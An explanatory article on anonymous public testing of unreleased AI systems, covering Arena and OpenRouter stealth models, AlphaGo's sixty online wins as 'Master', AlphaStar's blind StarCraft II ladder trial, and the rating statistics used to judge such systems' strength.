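# Anonymous public testing of unreleased AI systems

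## What anonymous public testing is and how strength is measured

In an anonymous public test, members of the public use or compete against an unreleased AI system without knowing which system it is or who made it. One such test began on 22 October 2026, when a model labelled "Kibitz" appeared on Arena, a website where visitors put a request to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer. Users asked Kibitz for a pelican on a bicycle, a helicopter that comes apart on screen and a courtyard with a pagoda and cherry trees, and some compared its work with that of the leading named models. 字母榜's *Kimi K3.1藏不住了* (2026) reported that by the next day, an account on X that tracks AI models had tested how Kibitz divides text into units and had tentatively linked it to Kimi, the model family of the Chinese company Moonshot.

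The practice is about ten years old. Most of the evidence about it comes from a handful of cases:

- "Master", an account that beat professionals on two Go servers in the winter of 2016–17, was a new version of AlphaGo, the Go program of Google's London company DeepMind.
- AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy video game StarCraft II, played on the game's public ladder (its ranked matches between strangers) in 2019.
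- Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, played in an online league in 2022.
- "gpt2-chatbot", which appeared on Arena in spring 2024, was OpenAI's GPT-4o.
- "Quasar Alpha", which appeared in April 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes software developers' requests on to many companies' models, was OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

OpenRouter uses the term "stealth model" for a model, such as Quasar Alpha, that the marketplace offers without naming its developer. Such models are now routine. In November 2026, OpenRouter's *Stealth* page listed Crouton Alpha, a free model whose provider had chosen to remain anonymous during the preview.

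### What counts as an anonymous public test

In anonymous public testing, the system must be unreleased and the people using it must not know what it is. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's policy as of 30 April 2026, gives a workable definition of "unreleased": outsiders cannot download the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), and no public service or programming interface offers it.

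Anonymity needs a careful definition, because every model in an Arena battle is unnamed until the user votes. The site then shows both names, as Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) explained in *Chatbot Arena* when they launched it. This is simply a blind comparison for released models, but an unreleased model stays anonymous after the vote because the site shows only its codename.

Unlike anonymous public testing, a closed beta is limited to testers the developer picks, who know whose product they are using and have often promised not to talk about it. A named preview is open to anyone but identifies the developer. Arena also allows a named preview if the developer announces it openly, confirms in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, and makes the model generally available within two weeks of the score appearing.

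In a laboratory match, the developer chooses the opponent and the conditions, as in AlphaGo's first trials. According to Google's blog post *AlphaGo*, the program lost one of 500 games against other Go programs, then played a match against an invited professional, Fan Hui.

The public trial of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, is a borderline case of anonymous testing. Blizzard, the game's publisher, announced the trial beforehand in *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, and only players who opted in could be matched against AlphaStar. Each match was still anonymous because players didn't know which of their opponents was the program.

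### Why developers withhold the name

People play differently against a machine they recognise. A StarCraft player who knows that the opponent is AlphaStar may drop their usual plan and look for odd tactics that the program handles badly. DeepMind wanted to test the program under consistent conditions, against players using what Blizzard called "their usual mix of strategies". Wins and losses also counted towards players' ordinary rankings, which gave people a reason to play properly.

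With chatbots, the worry is that a company's reputation will sway users. A user who sees a famous company's name may forgive a weak answer, and one who dislikes the company may not try the model at all. LMArena, as Arena called itself for a time, gave reducing bias as a purpose of its anonymous format. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a keyword filter that discards conversations in which a model's or company's name comes up. Without such a filter, a voter could ask each chatbot who made it.

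Developers also want to see how a model performs in real work. OpenRouter's *“Stealth” model* (2025), which announced Quasar Alpha, warned users that the marketplace would log every prompt and answer so that it and the laboratory could learn how people used the model and where it fell short. 极客公园's *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), a Chinese survey of the practice, lists what such use can expose and a benchmark may miss: whether the model stalls inside a real codebase, calls its tools wrongly, or loses track of the goal in a long task. The free period also produces data that help a company set a price.

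Anonymity also lets a developer avoid being publicly linked to a failure. GeekWire printed a statement in which Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, called the Master games "unofficial" and said their purpose was "to check that it's working as well as we hoped". If the prototype had lost, DeepMind would not have had to tell anyone whose it was. A named test commits the developer publicly, and outsiders read it as a sign of confidence. The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan expected AlphaStar to beat everybody on the ladder, because DeepMind usually announced things only when it was very confident of the result. After AlphaStar fell short of that, Irpan (2019) concluded in *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions* that DeepMind had made the announcement partly for legal reasons, and that it was weaker evidence of the company's confidence than he had assumed.

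Arena's rules contain the same asymmetry. Once the site starts testing a public model, it completes the test and publishes the score. A developer can withdraw an unreleased model at any point and receives its score privately. LMSYS (2024), the research group that founded Arena, already set out separate procedures for released and unreleased models. A developer may also enter several private variants, meaning unreleased versions of a model whose scores it may keep to itself. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of Arena, found that a small group of favoured companies had tested many variants this way and released only the best performer. Because the variants were anonymous, the failures stayed off the public record.

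Finally, a codename can bring publicity, because people talk about the model as they try to guess who made it. 极客公园 argues that developers abroad have heard of many Chinese laboratories but never tried their models, and that an ordinary launch does not change this. They will try a mysterious free model when a company name would not persuade them to. Union Alpha processed about two billion tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) on its first day on OpenRouter in September 2026, according to AI前线's *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭！*. The total doesn't show how much of that use came from the mystery and how much from the model being free.

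Publicity conflicts with accurate measurement because it works best when users can almost guess who made the model, while a fair test requires that they can't. Once users settle on a guess, they judge the model with a brand in mind, even if the guess is wrong.

### Three questions and four dates

An outsider who meets an unnamed participant can ask whether it is a machine, whether it is stronger than anything known, and who made it. Each question needs different evidence, and answering one may not answer the others, though people often treat them as a single question.

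Evidence that a player is a machine comes from its behavior. *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players*, in Scientific American, reports that Go players suspected Master was a program because it was previously unknown and won dozens of fast games in a row on two servers. According to another Scientific American report, StarCraft players became suspicious of three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, and replays showed actions that a human hand could hardly perform. These signs don't require great strength, since even a mediocre program can keep an inhuman schedule. On Arena and OpenRouter, everyone already knows that the participants are machines, so no such evidence is needed.

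A system's strength can be measured only by its results against opponents whose own strength is known. It also matters which opponents the system faces. Google DeepMind (2019) reported that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on Blizzard's game server. This is an excellent result, but it doesn't show how the program compared with the best professionals.

Of the three, the system's maker is the hardest to infer from performance. Great strength narrows the candidates to the few organisations that could have built the system, but does little to distinguish between them. Rumours connected Master with AlphaGo, but many observers suspected another team because scientists in China and South Korea had said they were working on the same thing. Attribution, which means establishing which developer made an unnamed system, therefore relies on evidence unrelated to quality. For language models,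 testers favour the tokeniser, which cuts text into the units, or tokens, that the model processes. Its vocabulary differs between model families, so the number of tokens in a given sentence can indicate which family a model belongs to. Testers also look at error messages and habits of phrasing. However, companies can build on one another's openly published models, so a matching tokeniser is better evidence of the model's family than of the company that made it.

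The main cases differ in what people didn't know. StarCraft players were told who had made the AI before the first match, but not which opponent it was. Arena voters know they are judging AI models without knowing who made them. Master's opponents could see how strong it was and suspected it was an AI, but they didn't learn who was behind it until Hassabis confirmed it.

Four dates are worth comparing for any of these tests: when the developer had the system, when it first appeared unnamed, when outsiders guessed its maker, and when the maker confirmed it. Quasar Alpha provides two of them. OpenRouter announced it on 3 April 2025, and OpenRouter's *Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha Reveal* (2025) identified it and a second stealth model as tests of GPT-4.1 on 14 April. The warning time is the number of days between the first sign that outsiders could have read and the developer's confirmation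 or release. For Quasar Alpha it was at most eleven days, because the first readable sign may have come some days after the model first appeared.

The other two dates are harder to establish. Only the developer knows when it had the system, and it may never disclose this. The date of the guess should be that of the first guess supported by evidence others could check, because when thousands of people are guessing, somebody will name the right company on the first day by luck. Some tests have no fourth date, because a developer that withdraws a disappointing model from Arena has no reason to claim it.

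### Ratings and what they predict

Most claims about the strength of an unnamed system rest on some form of Elo rating, a number for playing strength that comes from chess. A single rating means nothing by itself. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one side beats the other. If player A's rating exceeds player B's by d points, the probability P that A wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

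At d = 0, the formula gives one half. Every 400 points of rating difference multiply the stronger side's odds of winning by ten.

| Rating gap | Odds for the stronger side | Chance of winning one game | Chance of winning ten in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.3 to 1 | 57% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% | 1% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% | 6% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 39% |

A real lead of 50 or 100 points is hard to notice in a few games because the weaker side still wins a good share of them. Long unbeaten runs are improbable even with a 200-point lead, so a long run against strong opponents suggests a very large gap.

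In the classic system, ratings change after every game. The players' ratings give an expected score, and the winner gains points in proportion to how far the result exceeded it. A constant called K sets the size of the change. If K is 32, a favourite with a 100-point lead gains about 12 points for a win and loses about 20 for a defeat. A newcomer's rating therefore lags behind its true strength at first, and a spectator who counts wins may notice a strong stranger before the rating reflects that strength. StarCraft II pairs players using its own number, the match-making rating (MMR), which has the same basic purpose.

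Arena began with Elo and switched to the Bradley–Terry model in December 2023. This model assumes that each competitor has a fixed, unknown strength and that the difference between two competitors' strengths determines each one's chance of winning, on the same curve as Elo's. Arena then estimates the strengths by finding the values that make the full set of recorded votes most probable.

The new rating method ignores the order of the games. This suits language models better than chess players, because a finished model does not improve with practice. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) gave this as a reason for the change and reported steadier ratings. The method counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. *Chatbot Arena* also acknowledged that companies can alter a model without notice while keeping its name. When LMSYS rated two versions of GPT-4 separately, the March version scored 1201 and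 the June version scored 1152.

A capability jump is a gain clearly larger than the differences between the best systems publicly known at the time. Go provides a clear example. Google DeepMind (2017) gave the AlphaGo version that beat the champion Lee Sedol a rating of about 3700, and the Master version about 4800. For a gap of 1100 points, the formula predicts that Master would win 99.8% of games against the older version, losing about one in 560. On Arena in December 2023, the leading model, GPT-4-Turbo, was rated 1217. That was 16 points above the March GPT-4 and 99 above the best model from any other company, Anthropic's Claude 2.1, which gives predicted win rates of 52% and 64%. The Go and Arena ratings can't be compared directly, because a rating has meaning only among competitors linked by games, but the predicted win rates can.

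Small leads can also be due to chance. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes before it treats a rating as stable. For a model evenly matched with its opponents, 1,000 votes give a win rate with a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, or roughly 20 rating points, so a 16-point lead could reflect no real difference. Early tests by users are far smaller. The stealth model Ox Alpha passed about eight of ten programming tasks in one test, ahead of several well-known models, but 极客公园 reports that its pass rate fell to about 63% in a larger retest.

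The rules of Go also determine who wins a game, whereas a win on Arena is one person's preference between two answers, so Arena ratings will not reflect improvements that users cannot recognise. Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters, which makes this less concerning for the kinds of question people were asking in 2023 and early 2024. The finding offers less reassurance about problems that only a few specialists could judge.

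Outsiders also need to see the results. On a Go server, anyone could watch the games and count the wins. Arena's public leaderboard, however, lists only models that the public can use. When an unnamed model has gathered enough votes, the site sends the rating to the developer and takes the model down. That rating is the best evidence of the model's strength, but the people whose votes produced it see only their own few battles.

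## Game records: AlphaGo's sixty wins as "Master"

As "Master", AlphaGo played on the Go servers Tygem in South Korea and Fox in China, where spectators could save the moves. More than 4,000 people watched the game against the Japanese champion Iyama Yuta, according to *Who's playing in Tygem?* (2017), a thread on the forum Life in 19x19 where amateurs discussed the games as they happened.

### Seven days, sixty games

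On 29 December 2016 an account named Magister won ten games on Tygem. Its opponents were all professionals, but not leading ones, with ranks from 1 to 6 dan on a scale that ends at 9. The account was renamed Master on 30 December, and champions began to play it. Ke Jie, the world number one, lost to it twice that day, and so did Park Junghwan, the top South Korean. Park lost twice more on 31 December, once by half a point, and Master ended the year with 30 wins and no losses.

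Master moved to Fox on 1 January and played one game that day. It won ten games on 2 January, nine on 3 January and ten on 4 January. Over the whole run, it beat 44 professionals, including Park five times and Ke three times.

The games were very fast. On Tygem, players usually had three periods of 20 seconds and no other thinking time. A player keeps a period by moving within 20 seconds and loses after overrunning all three. Park lost his first game this way. On Fox, players usually had one minute and then three periods of 30 seconds. As an exception, the veteran Nie Weiping got 60-second periods because of his age.

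Forty-five of the sixty games ended in resignation. Fourteen were decided by counting territory, and Master won these by small margins, between half a point and seven and a half points. A program like AlphaGo picks the move with the best estimated chance of winning, regardless of the size of the win, so the small margins don't show that the games were close.

One other game, played on 4 January just after Master's 51st win, ended without a winner when Chen Yaoye's computer lost its connection. In *Is AlphaGo the Master?*, a report for the American Go E-Journal, Dou (2017) explained that a game dropped after so few moves technically counted as a draw, and reported that spectators joked that Chen had broken the streak. The usual tally of 60–0 leaves this game out. Chen played Master again later that day and lost by a point and a half.

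After the 59th win, a message in Chinese appeared under Master's name on Fox. NextShark's *Mysterious ‘Go’ Master Who’s Been Destroying World’s Top Players* translated it as "I'm AlphaGo's Doctor Huang". Aja Huang, a DeepMind engineer, had been entering the program's moves by hand. Gu Li, a former world champion, then lost the 60th game, and Demis Hassabis confirmed on Twitter that both accounts were a new prototype of AlphaGo. In his statement, which GeekWire printed, he said that the unofficial testing was complete and that AlphaGo would play full-length games later in the year.

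### What observers concluded before the announcement

Observers had recognised by the second day that Master was a machine. On 30 December Ali Jabarin, a European professional, was at a tournament in China with Ke Jie and watched Master reach 20–0. In a Facebook post that a member copied into *Who's playing in Tygem?*, he called the account "definitely some strong computer" but did not know whether it was AlphaGo. He wrote that Ke kept repeating that it was too strong.

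The way the account played supported this conclusion. Forum members noticed that it played about ten games a day, between 10 am and 10 pm Chinese time. One of them later recalled that on Tygem it had made each move in seven or eight seconds, whether the position was simple or difficult. On 2 January another member, who had looked through several games, saw "a large gap in skill level" between the program and the professionals.

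A few details seemed to suggest that Master was human. The day before the announcement, Kotaku Australia reported that Jabarin had received a polite message declining a match. It also mentioned a reward of about $14,000 for any professional who could beat Master, but Gu Li had made that offer. We now know that a person was operating the account for the program, which easily explains the polite message. Observers had assumed that Master had to be either a human or a machine.

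They agreed much less about who had made it. Dou described an "essentially universal consensus" that Master was an AI and a heated debate about whether it was AlphaGo, with opinion moving towards yes. The Next Web's *Google secretly squared off its AI against leading Go players* (2017) traced the AlphaGo rumour to a Chinese newspaper, the Western China Metropolis Daily. The evidence behind the guess was mostly circumstantial:

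- On Fox, Master's name carried a crown that another program, Xing Tian, did not have. One forum member took this as a sign of a connection with AlphaGo.
- On 29 December the magazine Science News had promoted an article with the words "AlphaGo: Now I am the master". The account took the name Master a day later.
- When people suggested to Huang that Master was AlphaGo, he replied only "interesting".

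The crown shows at most that the server's operator treated the account as special, and the Science News headline looks like a coincidence. Huang's reply is better evidence, because he had answered a similar rumour differently ten months earlier.

That rumour concerned a Tygem account called "deepmind". In February 2016, CutFirstThinkLater's forum post *AlphaGo seems to be on Tygem... and it seems quite strong* relayed a Korean news channel's report that the account might be AlphaGo preparing for its match with Lee Sedol. The account was registered as British and had suddenly become stronger in December. Kim Chan-wu, a professional player and AI programmer, found its judgement machine-like. The news report also took one defeat as a sign that the supposed program struggled with unusual openings, but another forum member pointed out that the winner of that game often played the same opening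 against everyone. Huang said he was playing on the account himself. Some members doubted this because he was a strong amateur and the account had beaten professionals, but its recent record was an unremarkable 11 wins and 9 losses.

Experts had already credited a machine with games that, according to Huang, a human had played. In January 2017, observers had much better evidence of how strong Master was, but hardly any better evidence of who had made it.

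Public information about AlphaGo's plans made it seem less likely that "Master" was AlphaGo. Players had reason to expect the program online under its own name, because Google had reserved accounts on the leading Chinese and Korean servers and Huang had said that AlphaGo would use a name ending in "Bot" if it played. Kotaku Australia argued, reasonably but wrongly, that a company which had publicised its earlier matches so heavily was unlikely to release a champion-beating program unannounced. One forum member suggested that "Master" was a successor with a new name, in which case Huang had not lied about AlphaGo.

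After Huang's message, Ke Jie, one of Master's opponents, wrote on the Chinese network Weibo that he had known Master's identity from the beginning. His earlier comments therefore can't count as independent evidence. For example, he had said that Master was much better than Xing Tian. The forum had repeated this along with an estimate that Xing Tian was about as strong as the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and readers took his comment as a professional's impression of an unknown player.

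Even Huang's message did not convince everyone. Ten minutes after posting a picture of it, a forum member declared the matter settled. Six minutes later, another reported that DeepMind's website and Twitter accounts had nothing about it, and asked why Huang had written "of AlphaGo" and not "of DeepMind". A third wondered whether a human had been playing with a program's help. The argument ended only when Hassabis made his statement.

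### Rival programs

By early 2017 several other teams were building strong Go programs, so doubts that Master was AlphaGo had some basis. Fortune (2016) carried a Reuters report in March 2016 that a Chinese team planned to challenge AlphaGo. On 2 January 2017 a contributor to *Who's playing in Tygem?* listed the other candidates then known: DeepZenGo from Japan, Xing Tian, Fine Art (under its Chinese name, Jueyi), the Korean program Dolbaram, and an account called GodMoves, rumoured to be connected with the Taiwanese computer maker Acer. The contributor included Dolbaram mainly because Master had registered from Korea and it was the only South Korean program they could think of.

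Master's most serious rival was Fine Art, a program made by Tencent, which also owned Fox, the server Master moved to on 1 January. Fine Art had already played anonymously on Fox. Synced (2017), in an interview with team leader Liu Yongsheng, reported that it began playing under a pseudonym in August 2016 and beat its first professional on 23 August. On 4 September, under another pseudonym, it beat a professional eight times in a row. It began playing under its own name on 1 November. CGTN's *Chinese AI beats top Go masters* dates the secret testing to December 2016, but Synced's account is more detailed and draws on an interview with the project's leader.

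Liu's reason for these tests was much like Hassabis's. Once ordinary players could no longer beat the program, his team struggled to judge its strength or find its weaknesses, and top professionals helped them do both.

Fine Art's maker was still not common knowledge two months after the program stopped using pseudonyms. The forum's list of 2 January gave the link with Tencent as a rumour.

Fine Art's results made it unlikely that it was Master. It had drawn 1–1 with Ke Jie on 19 November and beaten Park 5–1 on 28 November. By 9 March 2017 it had won 406 games and lost 128, a win rate of 76%. At that rate, the chance of winning sixty games in a row is about one in 14 million. Even at the roughly 90% win rate it reached against champions after mid-February, the chance would be about one in 550. The comparison is rough because the two programs did not face exactly the same opponents.

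DeepZenGo was weaker still by its makers' estimate, which Kotaku Australia reported as about 500 Elo points behind AlphaGo in 2016. It had also played online under an alias, but observers knew about the alias and reportedly saw a different style of play. One of the people behind Zen, posting as Yamato, was himself sharing the Science News headline about AlphaGo.

These records could rule out the versions of Fine Art and DeepZenGo that people had seen, but not Tencent or the Zen team, since either might have made a sudden improvement in private, as DeepMind had. A forum member had passed on a prediction that the UEC Cup, a computer Go tournament held in Tokyo in March 2017, would solve the mystery, but AlphaGo's team declined its invitation. Fine Art beat DeepZenGo in the final.

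### What sixty straight wins prove

A winning streak gives a minimum estimate of strength, and the calculation is short. Let p be Master's chance of winning one game. If p stays the same and the games do not influence one another, the chance of winning n games in a row is p^n. By the usual convention, we reject any value of p that would produce such a streak less than 5% of the time. This leaves a lower bound on the win rate of

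p = 0.05^(1/n)

For ten wins, the bound is about 74%, which corresponds to an Elo rating gap of about 180 points between Master and its average opponent.

| End of day | Wins without a loss | Lower bound on win rate | Elo gap over average opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 December | 10 | 74% | about 180 |
| 30 December | 20 | 86% | about 320 |
| 31 December | 30 | 90% | about 390 |
| 2 January | 41 | 93% | about 450 |
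| 3 January | 50 | 94% | about 485 |
| 4 January | 60 | 95% | about 515 |

Jabarin's judgement on 30 December was not hasty, because most of the evidence came from the early games. The first twenty wins established a gap of 320 points, and the next forty added only about 200.

A perfect record puts no upper bound on a player's strength, because only defeats could distinguish a very strong player from an unbeatable one. With a rating lead of 400 points over its opponents, Master would have had about a 0.3% chance of going 60–0. The chance is 55% with a lead of 800 points and 90% with 1,100. The games therefore give good reason to doubt the 400-point lead but almost no reason to choose between the other two. Fine Art's 128 defeats do allow an estimate, since its win rate of 76% corresponds to a lead of about 200 points.

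The strength of the opponents also matters. Master's ten wins on the first day were against lesser-known professionals, which would be a fine result for a leading human but doesn't prove something new. Against Ke and Park alone, Master won all eight games, which gives a lower bound of 69% on its win rate, or about 140 points. That is still a clear lead over the best humans, but much less than 515.

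The sixty games were also not fully independent. Several professionals played again after losing, and may have been discouraged or have tried risky experiments. On 4 January the Taiwanese professional Zhou Junxun tried copying Master's moves symmetrically across the board, and lost. Counting each of the 44 opponents once, as if rematches added no information, lowers the bound only to 93%, or about 460 points.

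Spectators also tend to notice accounts that are winning. An evenly matched player wins ten straight games about once in a thousand attempts, so somebody on a busy server will always be on a lucky run. Twenty straight wins would happen about once in a million, so by the second day luck was no longer a plausible explanation for Master's streak. The choice of opponents can distort records too. In CutFirstThinkLater's thread, a member explained that Tygem's best players often refuse weak challengers, and gave the example of a top player with a record of only 406 wins and 391 losses. A strong account can therefore have a mediocre record, which makes sixty wins over professionals more impressive.

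The speed of the games is a more serious objection, because it affected all sixty. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, told Scientific American that fast games favour the computer, though he expected the results to correlate strongly with those of slow tournament games. A player can't read out a complicated fight in 20 seconds, while the program had time to spare. The streak thus measured Master's lead in fast Go. In May 2017 the same version beat Ke Jie 3–0 in long games, but three wins give a lower bound of only 37% on its win rate, so the case for a large lead in slow games depends on both sets of results.

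Outsiders also had trouble comparing Master with the older AlphaGo. That version had beaten Lee Sedol 4–1, but even a program that wins 95% of its games has about a 23% chance of losing at least one game out of five, so the old AlphaGo might have been able to win sixty fast games too. The streak showed that Master was far stronger than professionals at this speed, but not that it was stronger than every program already known.

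In October 2017, DeepMind's *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) introduced a successor that had learned Go only by playing against itself, and charted the ratings of the earlier versions. Master was rated 1,100 points above the version that beat Lee, about twice the lead over professionals that the sixty wins could establish.

These ratings compare programs only with each other, so the lead may not hold against humans. In May 2017 DeepMind put the gap between the two versions at three handicap stones (extra stones the weaker side places before the game begins), but cautioned that Master did not have this advantage over top human players.

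The jump also looks less sudden on this chart. AlphaGo gained about 600 points in the five months between its matches with Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol in March 2016, or 120 a month. At that pace, it would have gained about 1,100 more by the end of December. Anyone who had seen the ratings and assumed steady progress would have predicted Master's strength quite well. Outsiders did not have the full chart, but they knew that AlphaGo had gone from beating a European champion to beating Lee in five months.

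Master ran on four of Google's specialised AI chips, compared with 48 for the Lee version, and observers were unlikely to guess that it needed so little hardware. In the 2016 discussion of the "deepmind" account, one forum member had doubted that the company could afford to keep AlphaGo's full hardware running for online games. The smaller hardware requirement had weakened that argument by the end of the year.

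### Checking the moves against another program

A game record contains every move as well as the result, and a strong enough program can judge each move by estimating the player's chance of winning before and after it. The size of the drop measures the mistake. This method could reveal an exceptional player after very few games, but in 2016 no publicly available program was strong enough to judge Master.

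In *Learning from the Master* (2017), a forum member named Cassandra described running all sixty games through Crazy Stone. In its estimates, Master's advantage usually became decisive by around move 90 or 100, though in a few games, including the ninth, the turning point came between moves 150 and 170. This gave a useful picture of how the games went, but Crazy Stone was a much weaker player. On DeepMind's chart, it stood at about 1900, some 2,900 points below Master. The version people were using may have been stronger than that, since Liu told Synced that Crazy Stone had improved greatly in the past year by adding neural networks, but it was still no match for Master. When it rated one of Master's moves poorly, nobody could tell which program was wrong.

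DeepMind (2017) later singled out Master's early invasion of the corner at the "3-3 point", three lines in from each edge, as a move that defied conventional theory but proved sound. After losing to Master, Gu Li wrote that AlphaGo had overturned Go players' control and judgement (Morris, 2017, *Google's AlphaGo AI Runs the Table on Asia's Go Champs*). By mid-January professionals were copying Master's ideas in their own tournament games.

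Judgements of single moves could be unreliable. On 20 January 2017 Huang disclosed that he had entered two wrong moves, one in the ninth game and one in the game against Iyama, both of which Master won. The Japanese professional Ohashi Hirofumi replied that he had found the first move strange but had thought the second was good. According to posts in *Who's playing in Tygem?*, Huang told him that the second was a misclick.

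Master's style did not identify its maker either. One forum member counted 30 games in which Master held the centre of the board at the end, and 15 in which its opponents did. Strong programs had favoured the centre for years, so this was consistent with a machine but did not indicate which one. Some of Master's apparently new moves were old. A corner enclosure it favoured, rare among modern professionals, had appeared in hundreds of earlier games, some of them 200 years old. Comparing Master directly with AlphaGo would have required a copy of the program, which DeepMind had not released, or a large collection of its games, and AlphaGo had played only about a dozen in public.

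Free programs have since removed much of this difficulty. A deep-learning version of the program Leela came out in February 2017. Its successor, Leela Zero, learned from self-play as AlphaGo Zero had, and became strong enough for amateurs to check AlphaGo's choices at home. In *O Meien on AlphaGo*, a forum member used it to check a move from the Lee Sedol match that had fascinated the professional O Meien, and Leela Zero's analysis supported AlphaGo's choice. A spectator watching a new Master today could run a few of its games through such a program to see whether it made fewer mistakes than any human does.

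Free Go engines have made superhuman play much weaker evidence of a secret project. Anyone can now copy an engine's moves, so an unknown account that plays almost perfectly may belong to a cheat. A reference program also can't reliably measure a player stronger than itself, because it may count a better move as a mistake, as Crazy Stone could with Master. Outsiders would have to see a new system beat the public engines over many games to know that it had surpassed them.

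## Blind trials against human players: AlphaStar and Cicero

Master's streak was easy to see because one professional after another played it and lost. This kind of evidence is harder to find on a ranked ladder. StarCraft II's matchmaking system pairs players with similar ratings, so someone who keeps winning meets stronger and stronger opponents. Once their rating has settled, even very good players win only about half their games, unless they are so strong that the system can't find equally strong opponents.

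DeepMind tested AlphaStar on the StarCraft II ladder in the summer of 2019, and Meta tested Cicero in an online Diplomacy league three years later. Players found AlphaStar's accounts within three weeks, but nobody exposed Cicero during its 40 games.

### How DeepMind set up the StarCraft trial

AlphaStar was already famous when the trial began. In December 2018, an early version had beaten two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by five games to none each. Many viewers complained that it had won through speed. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, largely agreed after studying the replays. In every game it won against MaNa, AlphaStar fought for at least one five-second stretch at almost 500 actions a minute or more, while professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 in combat. The early version could also see the whole map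 at once, while a human sees only one screen of it.

DeepMind put stricter limits on the version that played on the ladder. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, reported that this version could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds and had to move a camera around the map, as people do. About 110 milliseconds passed between a change on screen and the program's response. It also decided in advance when to look at the game next, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could react late to a surprise. It averaged between 183 and 211 effective actions a minute, depending on which side it played, which was slightly more than human players averaged, but its peaks were lower than theirs.

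These limits were meant to make the contest fair, but they also helped keep the trial blind. Korzekwa pointed out that superhuman speed would probably have shown opponents they were playing a program.

Blizzard announced the trial on 10 July 2019, and most players on the European server opted in. The company did not reveal when or how often AlphaStar would play. The program used anonymous accounts and was not given its opponents' identities. It played on only four maps because Blizzard had changed the set shortly before the test, and only four of the maps used in training remained. Neither the accounts nor the map limit made it conspicuous, since human players often used anonymous accounts and could also limit themselves to four maps.

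StarCraft II has three "races", called Terran, Protoss and Zerg, with different units and buildings. DeepMind trained a separate neural network to play each one and tested them at three stages:

- The supervised version had only learned to imitate people, from 971,000 recorded games. It played 30 games with each race.
- The midpoint version had also trained for 27 days in a league of AlphaStar programs that played one another. It played 60 games with each race.
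- The final version had trained in the league for 44 days. It played 30 games with each race.

The supervised version, which had only copied human games, reached an average MMR of 3,699, above 84% of players. The final version ranked above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 players on the European server who had been active enough to have a league place.

| Race | Supervised version, MMR | Final version, MMR | Final version, wins |
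|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 | 25 of 30 |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 | 18 of 30 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 | 18 of 30 |

The final version won 61 of 90 games. This was a lower win rate than Master's 60–0, partly because the matchmaking system kept pairing AlphaStar with strong opponents, including many professionals.

### What the ratings mean

Blizzard's model treats each player's performance as varying from game to game around a fixed strength, in the shape of a bell curve. The player who performs better on the day wins. If the players' ratings are r₁ and r₂, the first player's chance of winning is

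P = Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / (400 × √(2 + u₁² + u₂²)) )

Here u₁ and u₂ measure how uncertain the two ratings are, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its middle. DeepMind used the lowest uncertainty the system allows, 0.1 for each player. The bottom of the fraction then comes to about 568, so

P ≈ Φ(gap / 568)

Suppose AlphaStar's Protoss network, rated 6,275, meets a player rated 5,800. Dividing the 475-point gap by 568 gives about 0.84. About 80% of a standard bell curve lies below 0.84, so AlphaStar should win about four games out of five.

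The Elo formula would give a 94% chance of winning for the same gap. An 80% chance corresponds to a gap of about 240 Elo points, so one point of MMR is worth roughly half a point of Elo.

For the first two versions, DeepMind let the ladder update the ratings in the usual way. For the final version, it calculated the rating that made the full set of results most probable. The researchers checked this method on the last 200 matches of TLO, who was by then helping the project and is one of the paper's authors. They estimated his rating at 6,334, and the game had reported an average of 6,336.

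The method is sound, but thirty games is a small sample. By the same formula, each final rating has a margin of error of about 260 to 300 points either way. The 227-point gap between Protoss and Terran could easily be luck, while the 440-point gap between Protoss and Zerg probably reflects a real difference. Results against particular races are even less certain. The estimate for AlphaStar's Zerg ranged from 5,531 to 6,500 depending on which race it faced, and the highest figure came from only six games.

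Based on TLO's rating, the formula gives the final version of AlphaStar a 46% chance of beating him when it plays Protoss and 19% when it plays Zerg. An earlier version beat him 5–0 in December 2018, but it was faster and could see more, and he was playing Protoss, not his usual race. The blind trial therefore made AlphaStar look weaker than the public demonstration had.

Even this assessment depends on the opponents not knowing whom they were playing. Vinyals and colleagues cautioned that the trial did not directly measure how well people could exploit the program by playing it repeatedly. In DeepMind's announcement of the results, *AlphaStar* (2019), MaNa said he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses. A rating earned against unprepared opponents may overstate how well the program would do against professionals who had studied it.

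### How players found the accounts

Players started looking for AlphaStar soon after Blizzard's announcement, and many posted replays of games in which they thought they had met it. *Map*, a page on the replay-sharing site Spawning Tool, records a game from 22 July in which a Protoss player called "IIIIIIIlllll" won in just over five minutes. The account was then in the Diamond league, two levels below Grandmaster, the highest. The uploader described it as the "real Alphastar". The uploader may have written this after the account became well known, but the word "real" suggests that people were already posting false sightings.

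By 28 July, commentators on Reddit had picked out three accounts. According to Gong's *Where's AlphaStar?*, a report for the Chinese broadcaster CGTN, they had noticed that all three had "barcode" names, made up of capital I's and small l's that look almost the same on screen. Each account had also played 60 games, with two winning 53 and the third 52.

None of these facts alone was conclusive. Many people used barcode names to hide their identities, and a professional on a new account would also win most games at first. The matching game counts were much harder to explain.

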